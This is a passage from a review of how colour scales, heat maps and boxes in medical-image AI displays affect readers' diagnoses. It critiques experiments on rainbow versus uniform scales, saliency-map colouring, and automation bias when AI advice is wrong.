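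Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, then looked for a drawback to this advantage. By his count, jet contains six distinct colour categories, viridis four and a plain blue scale two. In three online experiments, colourful scales made people more likely to notice changes in the overall distribution of values, but less likely to notice small local ones. With scales of few colours, people were equally likely to notice both kinds of change, but less sensitive overall. Participants did better when they could switch between two scales.

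Reda's results suggest that jet may help viewers see an overall pattern, such as reduced blood flow across half of the brain, but hinder them in seeing a local one, such as a 5 mm metastasis. However, the maps were artificial, and the participants weren't reading scans. A false positive in Reda and Szafir's experiment was a mistaken judgement that two patterns came from different sources. Seeing a false border around a lesion is a different error, so their result doesn't rule out the false edges described above.

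Rainbow scales also help viewers read a value off the colour bar. A grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one, which makes its value hard to judge, and changes in hue reduce this error. *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2023) comes from writers who had each discouraged rainbow scales in earlier articles.

### What each type of scale is good for

| Scale | How lightness changes | Good for | Main weakness |
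|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Rises steadily | Fine detail | Exact values are hard to read |
| Hot-iron (black, red, yellow, often white) | Rises, often unevenly | Drawing attention to high values | Some versions are nearly flat at the top |
| Viridis or cividis | Rises steadily | General use, including by people with red-green deficiency | Fewer distinct colours than a rainbow |
| Diverging (two colours that meet in a neutral one) | Usually reverses at the centre | Values above and below a reference | Misleading if the centre is in the wrong place |
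| Stepped | Jumps at fixed thresholds | Established categories | Hides differences within each band |
| Jet or another rainbow | Rises and falls | Reading values and comparing overall patterns | False edges and hidden differences |

Grey is excellent for the scan itself but a poor choice for an overlay, since the reviewer couldn't tell the map from the anatomy.

Hot-iron scales follow an intuitive order, like the colours of metal heating up, but equal steps in the data don't always look equal. Kovesi found flat spots in "hot", MATLAB's version. It reaches yellow three quarters of the way up and then fades to white, so lightness changes by only about three units across the top quarter of the data range. This makes the peak of a saliency map hard to locate.

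Diverging scales suit measurements that can be abnormal in both directions. With the neutral colour at the normal T1 value, the two heart patients mentioned earlier would appear in opposite colours. Diverging scales also suit saliency maps with negative values, but the software has to put the neutral colour at zero. Kovesi warns that many programs rescale the data before applying the colours. If a map runs from −0.1 to 0.4 and the software stretches a blue-white-red scale across that range, white falls at 0.15. A pixel with the value 0.1 then turns pale blue, which wrongly suggests that it lowered the score.

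In the usual blue-white-red scale, lightness reverses at white, which can create a false line there and hide small differences between values on either side. Pure blue is also much darker than pure red, so a negative value looks more extreme than a positive one of the same size. Kovesi suggests a scale from blue through grey to yellow, which gets steadily lighter and so avoids the reversal.

A stepped scale creates edges by design, as a cut-off does. The edges are useful if the thresholds have clinical meaning, but Sollmann and colleagues note that such thresholds are poorly established for most quantitative measurements.

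A colour scale that barely changes in lightness may also suit overlays. Kovesi found that such scales are almost useless on their own, because they hide fine detail, but work well over a shaded relief map, where the shading shows the shape of the terrain and the colour shows its height. The same may be true over a radiograph, which also shows its detail through lightness, since a coarse saliency map has no fine detail to lose. However, Kovesi's examples come from geology and landscapes, and he warns against combining the two layers with ordinary transparency blending, which many medical overlays use.

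## Experiments on the colour and form of the display

Lightness values predict where a colour scale will hide or exaggerate a difference. Researchers have run only a few experiments to test whether readers then make worse diagnoses. Most of those with medical readers used scans in which the colour shows a measurement, such as blood flow. Even fewer experiments tested the colouring of maps that explain an AI model.

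### Lesions in grey and in colour

The easiest test is whether people can tell which of two areas has the higher value. In *Effect of color visualization and display hardware on the visual assessment*, Zabala-Travers, Choi and colleagues (2015) showed readers 600 pairs of artificial images that resembled perfusion MRI scans of the brain. The images in each pair mirrored each other but differed slightly in intensity. Readers had to pick the more intense one, so guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers compared the jet, hot and grey colour scales on a medical-grade monitor, an ordinary monitor, a tablet and a phone.

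The jet colour map performed best for both high and low values on all four devices, and readers were faster with it. The largest difference in correct answers was 18% (confidence interval 6% to 30%). The hot colour map did about as well as jet for high values but worse than grey for low ones.

Jet's success could have been predicted from its lightness figures. Its lightness changes by 42 points over both the lowest and the highest quarter of the data range, compared with about 27 and 23 for an ordinary grey scale. Jet's lightness is nearly flat in the middle of the range, and the researchers report its advantage only for the two ends. The task also suited a rainbow scale, because readers compared whole images and never had to find a lesion or trace its edge.

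A 2019 study of real heart scans, summarised by Health Imaging, found the opposite ranking. Zabala-Travers and colleagues, from the FDA's imaging division, had twelve clinicians look for heart muscle with a poor blood supply on CT perfusion maps and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The clinicians read the same scans in grey, hot-iron and rainbow colours, in separate sessions. The AUC was 0.67 with grey, 0.61 with hot-iron and 0.56 with rainbow.

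With the rainbow scale, readers did little better than chance. They weren't good with grey either, so these maps were hard to read in any colour. Grey also gave the best agreement between readers on whether the damage went through the full thickness of the heart wall.

In the prostate half of the study, nine readers looked for tumours on MRI diffusion maps. Rainbow and grey showed a small tendency to do better than hot-iron, so the scale that came last for the heart was among the better two for the prostate.

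The same FDA division, DIDSR, published the raw data in *Color Scale Study*, whose documentation describes the design as not fully crossed. In the heart study, each of three groups of readers read only 70 of the 210 cases, half of them with a lesion. A group that happened to get harder patients would look less skilled than it was. This matters less for comparing the scales, since each reader saw the same patients in all three scales.

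The monitor settings are a bigger worry because readers saw the grey heart maps on displays calibrated to the GSDF, a standard that makes equal steps in grey look equal, but saw the coloured maps under ordinary RGB settings. The calibration may explain some of the grey maps' advantage. In the prostate study, the researchers added rainbow and hot-iron versions under the GSDF, which is the right way to check, but they didn't do this for the heart.

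In *Determination of Thresholds for Detection of Cerebellar Blood-Flow Deficits* (Stapleton, 1994), two experienced observers detected simulated defects in brain scans more accurately with either of two colour scales than with grey. The scans were SPECT images, which show blood flow using a radioactive tracer. The researchers simulated defects in the cerebellum on 300 patient images by lowering the tracer count by 0 to 12.5%.

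Pavel, Henderson and DeBruin (2022) report in *The Legacy of the TTASAAN Report* that the researchers mirrored one half of a brain to make a perfectly symmetrical image and then put the defect into it. One colour scale resembled hot-iron, and the other ran from blue through green to red. Colour helped most with the faintest defects, those below 10%, even though the readers had said they preferred grey.

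In a second experiment, the same two observers judged how large a defect had to be before it mattered clinically. Their thresholds ranged from a 5% to a 10% drop, and both set a lower threshold in colour than in grey. If an observer's threshold were 6% in colour and 8% in grey, for example, they would judge a region with a 7% drop abnormal in colour but normal in grey, even on the same scan.

The study had only two observers, and the symmetrical brain made their task unrealistically easy because any difference between the sides had to be a defect. Real brains are asymmetrical, so a scale that makes a 5% defect obvious will also make a harmless 5% asymmetry obvious.

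Pavel and colleagues nevertheless treat the case for colour in brain SPECT as settled. They advocate this type of scan, and one of them designed a colour scale that the review favours. The scale changes colour about every 2.7%, which they say reveals differences as small as 0.3 standard deviations. But if blood flow follows a normal distribution, roughly three quarters of healthy people differ from the average by more than that.

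Their illustrative case is weaker still. Doctors read a patient's scan as normal in grey, and reduced blood flow then became visible in colour. According to the caption, however, the grey images came from a poor-quality scan, and the patient was rescanned properly before the colour images were made. The difference could be due entirely to the better scan. They also cite more useful evidence from a study of stroke on MRI. Adding colour raised detection and agreement between readers by 23%, and the share of positive readings that were correct rose from 85.3% to 95.7%.

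The most likely reason colour helped with the brain and hurt with the heart is that the tasks differed. Stapleton's observers compared the two sides of the cerebellum, which means matching values across a distance, much as in the 2015 experiment. The heart readers were looking for a patch within a thin wall, where lightness shows the detail. In Reda's online experiments, colourful scales helped people see overall changes but not small local ones, which fits this explanation. It's still a guess, since the heart and brain studies also used different scanners and readers, and only the brain defects were artificial.

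Grey displays can also create false features. In heart perfusion MRI, a dark rim along the inner wall can be a sign of poor blood supply. Shin and Nayak argue in *Perceived Dark Rim Artifact in First-Pass Myocardial Perfusion Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that a visual illusion contributes to such rims. They simulated contrast agent passing through a heart, scanned two healthy volunteers, and displayed the images both in grey and in a colour scale with less variation in lightness. After they filtered the data, the signal near the border fell steadily, with no dip, so a dark rim that a viewer still saw there would not be present in the signal.

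### Scales built around a clinical question

A colour scale can work much better when its designer knows which values matter. *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos and colleagues, 2011) tested displays of shear stress, the friction of blood against the artery wall. Dangerous plaques tend to form where this stress is low. The researchers calculated it from CT scans and asked 21 medical students to mark every low-stress region. Some students used a rainbow scale and the others used a diverging scale that runs from red through white to black. All of them used both flat diagrams and 3D models of the arteries.

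| Display | Low-stress regions found, rainbow | Low-stress regions found, red-black |
|---|---|---|
| Flat diagram | 62% | 91% |
| 3D model | 39% | About 71% |

Students made only six false marks in the whole experiment, so the red-black group didn't get these results by marking everything. On the flat diagrams, students with the rainbow scale were faster, taking 47 seconds per image against 65 for the red-black group, but they missed far more.

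The rainbow group was just as confident as the red-black group. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a display by asking users what they like. Before the experiment, Borkin and colleagues had interviewed ten doctors and researchers about eight colour scales, and all but one preferred the rainbow, partly because they were used to it. They disliked plain grey because it made calculated values look like a raw scan.

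The size of the effect is hard to interpret, though, because the neutral colour on the red-black scale sat at the border between low and normal stress, so students could practically read the answer from the colours. With only two scales, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the rainbow's faults and how much from the well-placed midpoint. The midpoint also has a drawback. Even in the best condition, the regions that students missed were generally the smallest ones, with values close to the border.

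*AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* (2026) applies a similar idea to emergency heart CT. Muscle with a poor blood supply looks dark on these scans. The software outlines the heart muscle and colours each point blue if it is darker than that heart's average and red if it is brighter. Six readers assessed 119 patients with and without the colours, at least two weeks apart, and could still see the plain CT when the colours were on.

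Average sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the readers identified, rose from 34% to 46%. Specificity, the share of patients without it whom they correctly cleared, fell from 83% to 75%. For an average reader, that means about eight more correct detections among the 67 patients with the disease and four more false alarms among the 52 without it. Sensitivity rose by 19 points for experienced residents and 15 for experts but only 4 for juniors, so the colours seem to have helped people who already knew what to look for.

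The false alarms may come partly from the scaling. The software divides each heart's values by a measure of their variation, which stretches the harmless unevenness of a healthy heart over more of the colour range. Because the software compares every heart with its own average, a shortage of blood across the whole muscle might not show up in the colours. The experiment compared colour with no colour, so it can't show whether blue and red were a good choice.

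### Colouring a saliency map by the model's verdict

Saliency maps commonly use a colour scale from blue for unimportant areas to red for important ones, whatever the model's classification. A reader who sees only the colours can't tell whether the model classified the image as showing a fracture or no fracture. A physician in an earlier study suggested colouring the map according to the classification instead, and Famiglini and colleagues tested this on 18 spinal X-rays.

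In one experiment, 16 clinicians, half of them spine surgeons and half radiologists, were divided into two groups of eight. One group saw ordinary red-blue maps. The other saw maps in shades of red if the model predicted a fracture and in shades of blue if it predicted none, with stronger colour over the more important areas. Everyone could drag a slider to compare the map with the X-ray underneath.

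Clinicians who used the verdict colours were 4.9 percentage points less accurate, a difference of about one film in 20. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 and a confidence interval of about 4.4 to 5.4 points.

That interval is much too narrow for 16 people. The researchers had one accuracy figure per clinician and resampled these to 100 before testing, which treats the data as if many more clinicians had taken part. The paper's own effect size allows a rough check. It is 1.009, meaning that the gap between the groups is about as large as the typical spread within them. For eight clinicians per group, the ordinary calculation is

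spread within groups = 4.9 / 1.009 ≈ 4.9 points

standard error = 4.9 × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 2.4 points

95% interval = 4.9 ± 2.14 × 2.4

The range is from about 10 points worse to very slightly better. The data suggest that the verdict colours made results worse, but they may have made no difference.

The subgroup figures raise another problem:

| Films | Accuracy with verdict colours, compared with red-blue |
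|---|---|
| All 18 | −4.9 points |
| Map from the network's earlier layer | −8.3 |
| Map from the last layer | −5.6 |
| Model predicted a fracture | −5.5 |
| Model predicted no fracture | −8.4 |

Each clinician saw nine films with a map from the earlier layer and nine with a map from the last one, so the overall difference should be the average of −8.3 and −5.6, which is about −7. The reported −4.9 is also inconsistent with the split by the model's prediction, because any weighted average of −5.5 and −8.4 lies between them. Their plain average is about −7 too, so the error is probably in the overall figure. If so, the verdict colours did worse than reported, though calculating a proper interval would require the raw data.

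Even a correct figure wouldn't isolate the effect of colour, because the red-blue group read the model's verdict as text, while the other group had to work it out from the map. A clinician who forgot that blue meant "no fracture" would misread the model's answer as well as its explanation. Printing the verdict for both groups would have avoided this.

Familiarity may also matter. Famiglini and colleagues think the clinicians did better with the colours they already knew, and Sollmann and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on quantitative MRI, list a recognisable colour scheme among the features of a good map. The gap was 9.7 points for clinicians with up to five years' experience and 4.1 for those with more. If unfamiliar colours were the cause, practice might shrink the gap, but each clinician read only 18 films.

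The same experiment compared the two layers. Clinicians were 4.1 points more accurate with the finer maps from the earlier layer, but this is weaker evidence against always using the last layer than it seems, because the films differed as well as the maps. Both groups saw one set of nine films with the finer maps and another set of nine with the coarser maps. The researchers found no significant difference in how complex the clinicians thought the two sets were, and concluded that the maps must explain any difference in accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a single film that everybody gets wrong lowers the average for a set of nine by 11 points.

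### An accessible scale that didn't help

Cividis should make heat maps easier to use for people with a colour-vision deficiency. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 455 online participants, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment. Each participant saw 16 photographs with heat maps and judged whether an image classifier had labelled each photograph correctly. They also rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

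Everyone saw three colour scales: Cividis, BWR (blue through white to red) and Coolwarm (a softer blue-to-red scale). The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's score back through the network to the pixels.

Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, although participants said they were 73% confident. People with impairments were about as accurate as other participants but reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The table shows the size of these gaps, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 would mean that every unimpaired participant had a better rating than every impaired one.

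| Scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that the accessible scale, Cividis, failed to close the gaps between impaired and unimpaired participants and sometimes made them worse. The table does show larger gaps with Cividis than with BWR, but it only compares the two groups within each scale, not the same people across scales. The gap could have widened just because unimpaired participants found Cividis easier, even if impaired participants did no worse with it.

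The impaired group was also poorly suited to testing a colour scale for colour blindness. Only 55 of the 78 reported colour blindness, while the rest had low vision or another problem that changing the hues would not fix. Even 55 is suspiciously high, since an all-male sample of 455 would include about 36 at the usual rate of 8% in men.

The statistics are also inconsistent. The paper lists 377 unimpaired and 78 impaired people for every scale. With groups of that size, the confidence gap of 0.46 for Cividis should give a p-value below one in a billion, but the table gives 0.0016. BWR has a smaller gap than Cividis but also a smaller p-value, which can't happen if the groups are the same. Perhaps the Cividis and Coolwarm figures are based on ratings from far fewer people.

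Cividis may also have been unsuitable for some of the maps. LRP can produce negative values, and Cividis, unlike the other two scales, has no neutral colour to mark zero. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that an accessible scale solves every problem, but it is weak evidence against Cividis. The evidence is weaker still because accuracy was near chance, and a better scale can do little to help when hardly anyone can do the task.

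### Masks, contours and heat maps

The form of a map can change what people accept as a good match. Zhao and colleagues showed Grad-CAM maps of everyday photographs to 90 laypeople in three groups of 30. One group saw masks, which show only the areas above a cut-off. Another saw contours, and the third saw heat maps in colours that lighten steadily from dark red to yellow.

Each participant judged 60 maps. For each map, the screen showed nine versions with different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and participants selected every version they thought captured a particular object well. The number selected, from 0 to 9, measured how readily they accepted the map.

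Participants were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted 3.59 versions on average when the map covered the object and a lot of background, but 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. For the maps that covered too much, they accepted an average of 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks.

This is probably because people discount the dim outer parts of a heat map, while everything inside a mask looks equally important. Discounting the dim parts is sensible if they mattered less to the model. On a chest film, though, they often appear because the software enlarged a coarse grid, so the viewer would be forgiving an error because of how the map was displayed.

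Graded displays made people more responsive to real differences in quality. When the overlap between map and object (IoU) increased by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heat maps, but only 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heat maps wasn't significant, though participants rated contours as slightly harder work. For heat maps, the lower end of the displayed range most influenced what people accepted, which is another reason to be careful with cut-offs.

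These results concern plausibility, not faithfulness, because participants judged only whether the map covered a known object. They also chose among nine versions side by side, whereas a radiologist normally sees one. On chest films, the overlap between map and finding can be lower than any tested in the experiment. A 10 mm nodule under a round patch 48 mm wide gives an IoU of about 0.04, and Zhao and colleagues excluded maps below 0.05 because they expected people to reject them however they were displayed.

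### From scans to AI maps

The findings from scans apply best to anomaly maps. Both perfusion maps and anomaly maps describe the tissue, and readers of either have to find a small abnormal area or compare one side with the other. A colour scale that hides a faint defect in heart muscle could hide a faint lesion on an anomaly map for the same reason. If validation has established a threshold for disease, the developer can base the colour scale on it, as Borkin and colleagues did.

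These results apply less directly to saliency maps. The advantage of grey in the heart study may extend to finely detailed gradient maps, at least when they are shown beside the scan rather than over it, but probably not to a coarse Grad-CAM patch. Jet can still give such a patch a false border, but the reader has the original film and may check it. It is unknown how often a false border changes a diagnosis. Saliency values also have no normal range, so a designer can't copy the red-black artery scale.

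Users' preferences and confidence are poor guides to how well they perform with any kind of map. Stapleton's readers preferred grey but did better in colour. The doctors Borkin and colleagues interviewed preferred the rainbow colour map, but students using it missed many more regions and didn't notice that they were doing badly. Labarta and colleagues' participants were confident even though their answers were little better than guesses.

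None of these studies showed clinicians the same saliency map in both jet and a uniform scale such as viridis while keeping the wording of the model's prediction the same. Famiglini and colleagues came closest, but they changed both the colours and how clinicians learned the prediction. None of the studies varied the opacity of a saliency overlay on a medical scan or tested such overlays on clinicians with a confirmed colour-vision deficiency. The argument for dropping jet from saliency overlays is good, but it currently depends on lightness calculations and experiments with other kinds of image.

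## What maps do to reviewers' diagnoses

A faithful, well-coloured map is still useless if clinicians do just as well with the AI's answer alone. Testing this requires giving clinicians the same advice with and without the map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes such an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain MRI scans first on their own (82.5% accuracy), then with the AI's prediction (87.7%), and then with the prediction plus a SmoothGrad map (88.5%).

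If every surgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings per condition. The prediction added about 45 correct readings, and the map added about seven more, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. The surgeons also saw the map last, so some of that gain may have come from looking at the scan a third time.

### Why comparing AI with no AI can't credit the map

Had the experimenters left out the middle condition, accuracy would have gone straight from 82.5% to 88.5%, and the map might have got the credit for all six points. The gain has two parts:

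total gain = gain from the prediction + further gain from the map = 5.2 + 0.8

A study with only the first and last conditions measures the total effect but can't separate it into parts. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) ran such a study in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. They tested CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product that colours suspected abnormalities on a chest film from blue (low probability) to red (high). Six intensive-care doctors looked for pneumothorax on films taken with patients lying on their backs, which makes it hard to see. They recorded a diagnosis for each film, then viewed the same film with the heat map and recorded another.

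The three residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. The three experts' sensitivity barely changed, but their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. These are useful gains, and a hospital considering the software may not care which part of it produced them, but they don't show that the heat map helped. CXR-AID draws colour only when it detects something, so the heat map also shows whether the software found an abnormality. A line of text reading "abnormality, right side" might have helped the residents as much. Naming the finding, such as "pneumothorax", might have helped more, because the software also detects nodules and consolidation and its heat map doesn't show which of the three it has found. The doctors also got a second look at every film, which can improve a diagnosis without any AI.

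The residents improved most on the pneumothoraces that the software detected best. For large ones, the software alone had a sensitivity of 97%, and the residents' sensitivity rose from 71% to 89% with its help. For small ones, the software's sensitivity was only 45%, and neither group of doctors improved significantly.

### Grading eye photographs with and without a map

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, showed doctors a model's predictions both with and without a heat map. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. They worked unaided, with a bar chart of the model's predicted grades, or with both the chart and a heat map. The table shows how well they identified disease that was moderate or worse.

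| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with moderate or worse disease, reviewers who also saw the heat map would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so these small differences may be due to chance.

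With grades and heat map together, the ophthalmologists became more accurate for patients who had the disease and less accurate for patients who didn't, a difference the averages don't show. Colour could explain both changes if it makes readers quicker to call a spot a lesion, since they would then catch more real disease but also see disease in healthy eyes. Scaling each map separately could add to the false diagnoses by brightening the spots on healthy eyes.

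*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) analyses nine readers from the same project and gives their accuracy for diseased eyes alone. Readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the predicted grades and 61.5% with the map as well. The model alone scored 57.5%. The 4.6-point gain from adding the map is the best result for a saliency map in any of these medical experiments, but it leaves out the healthy eyes, where accuracy fell.

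### Sixty-eight user studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 studies of how saliency maps affect what people can do with images and image classifiers. Of these, 47 compared maps with no maps:

| Effect on performance | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to 155% because one study can appear in every row, for instance if maps improved diagnoses for some images and worsened them for others. The counts don't reflect the size of each effect, and Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

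Whether a map helped depended more on the task than on the method that produced the map. Maps often helped when people had to judge the AI itself, for example by spotting a bias, which is relevant to whether reviewers can catch a model's mistakes. They rarely helped when people had to judge the image. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped people classify everyday objects, and results were generally no better for difficult images, including medical scans and sonar images of mines.

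There were exceptions. People who received maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. One kind of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves, though two other kinds made them play worse by marking too few positions or too many.

Müller's explanation is that a map shows only where to look. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces, and maps didn't help, presumably because everyone already knew to look at the wrinkles and the hard part was estimating an age from them. A radiologist deciding whether a plainly visible nodule is malignant faces much the same problem, but a mark in the right place could greatly help one searching for a faint nodule behind the heart.

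The review has little evidence on that kind of search. Müller had to leave out several studies of it because, like the pneumothorax study, they didn't separate the map's benefit from the AI's. But older research on visual inspection shows that correct highlights help people find targets, while incorrect ones lead them to miss some targets and report others that aren't there. Müller likewise found that maps helped in the image tasks only when the AI was right.

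Better maps didn't reliably produce better decisions. The people estimating ages did equally well with normal and deliberately distorted maps. In another study, well-placed maps made participants agree with the AI whether or not it was correct. So a map that looks sensible can make oversight worse.

It is uncertain how far this applies to radiology. Only six of the 68 studies used medical images, at least 62% recruited laypeople, and barely half reported statistical tests of people's performance.

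### How far wrong advice sways readers without a map

Automation bias is strong even when the AI's output includes no picture. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

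| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the advice was good. Experience made a difference only when the advice was bad, and even then a suggested category alone was enough to make the most experienced radiologists wrong more often than right.

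Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of software in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. The figures therefore show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would do so in a real screening clinic.

A lack of marks can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but the result matters for any overlay because an unmarked film looks as if the software has cleared it.

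### Maps and boxes when the AI is wrong

A map might protect readers from bad advice by exposing the bad reason behind it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 226 of the clinicians received the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

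When clinicians used a standard model with explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline. That figure compares AI plus explanation with no AI, so it does not isolate the explanation's effect. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of the shortcut and still followed the model. They weren't radiologists, who might have been quicker to see that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. But the study is large and randomised, and it is stronger evidence than any of the smaller experiments in this area.

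*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, reports similar results. When radiologists consulted a correct suggestion, they had a 78% chance of diagnosing correctly, and when they consulted an incorrect one, they had a 72% chance of diagnosing incorrectly. Participants consulted the heat map frequently, but diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

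The most encouraging result comes from a test of boxes in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists read the same 90 chest films in four sessions at least a month apart, and the analysis covers five of the radiologists. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each film "Normal" or "Abnormal", and in the last it also drew a box around the suspicious area. The labels were the same each time, and 12 of them were wrong.

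| | No AI | Label only | Label and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, on 4 films wrongly labelled normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, on 8 films wrongly labelled abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

With boxes, the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. The difference in false alarms was not significant.

The gap in the first row is strange, though, because the sham AI drew boxes only on films it labelled abnormal, so the four cancers it missed looked the same in both sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other films saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for these four. That is possible, but the box session always came last, when the radiologists had already read every film three times. The gap is also only two or three readings out of 20, since five radiologists read four films each.

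In another session, the radiologists saw labels without boxes and were told that the patient's file would not include the AI's results, so it would not show when they had disagreed with the AI. Their false-alarm rate was also 80.5%. Adding a box therefore changed the rate no more than removing the record of disagreement did.

### Changing one's mind after a heat map

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tracked the decisions of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers step by step. Each participant reviewed three arm or hand examinations from a set of 21. They first judged the plain X-rays, then saw a Grad-CAM heat map for each image, and finally received the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

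| Examinations | Accuracy before AI | After the heat map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right (12) | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong (9) | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present (9) | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality (12) | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

When the AI was right, the heat map did not improve reviewers' accuracy; all of the improvement came with the verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after the heat map and slightly further after the verdict, though that decline was not statistically significant. On examinations with an abnormality, however, the drop after the heat map was significant (p = 0.015).

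The overall accuracy reported before AI, 52.2%, doesn't match the rows beneath it, which average 54% or 55% when weighted by number of examinations. So the heat map probably lowered overall accuracy slightly instead of raising it.

Participants saw the map before the AI's verdict, which may explain why the map was so unhelpful. Without the verdict, they could easily think a patch over a wrist marked a suspected fracture when the AI had rated the wrist normal. The study therefore compares a map alone with no AI, and can't show what a map adds once the reader knows the verdict. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants using a mobile phone and only 3% a diagnostic workstation.

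Students were easier to sway than qualified radiographers. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heat maps and 32.7% of the AI's verdicts, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for the radiographers. By the end, students had lost 9.6 percentage points of accuracy on the examinations that the AI got wrong, while radiographers had lost 4.3. On the examinations it got right, both groups gained similar amounts, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers.

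*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 15% of whom were still medical students, on heat maps, boxes, written reports, chatbots and combinations of these. Participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, and half of them trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best-rated combination, a box and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false.

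The physicians didn't like heat maps either. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated heat maps 2.73 for understandability, below the 3.24 they gave to an AI diagnosis with no explanation. Boxes scored 3.67.

The ranking of the formats is uncertain because each was tested on only two examples, so a single hard film could lower a format's rank. The finding that half of the participants trusted false diagnoses is more informative because it covers every format. However, it comes from a survey in which half of the AI's answers were wrong and only about four participants were radiologists.

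### Pointing to an area or giving a general reason

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining the same kind of AI advice. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, local explanations directed the physician to a specific area of the X-ray, while global explanations gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations.

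The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they weren't aware of the effect. A hospital therefore can't rely on its radiologists to report whether a display influences them. The experiment compared two explanations with each other, so it can't establish that pointing to an area is better than giving the advice alone.

Written explanations have similar effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 participants to work on radiology cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on the experiment, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses, the format most familiar to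 doctors, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

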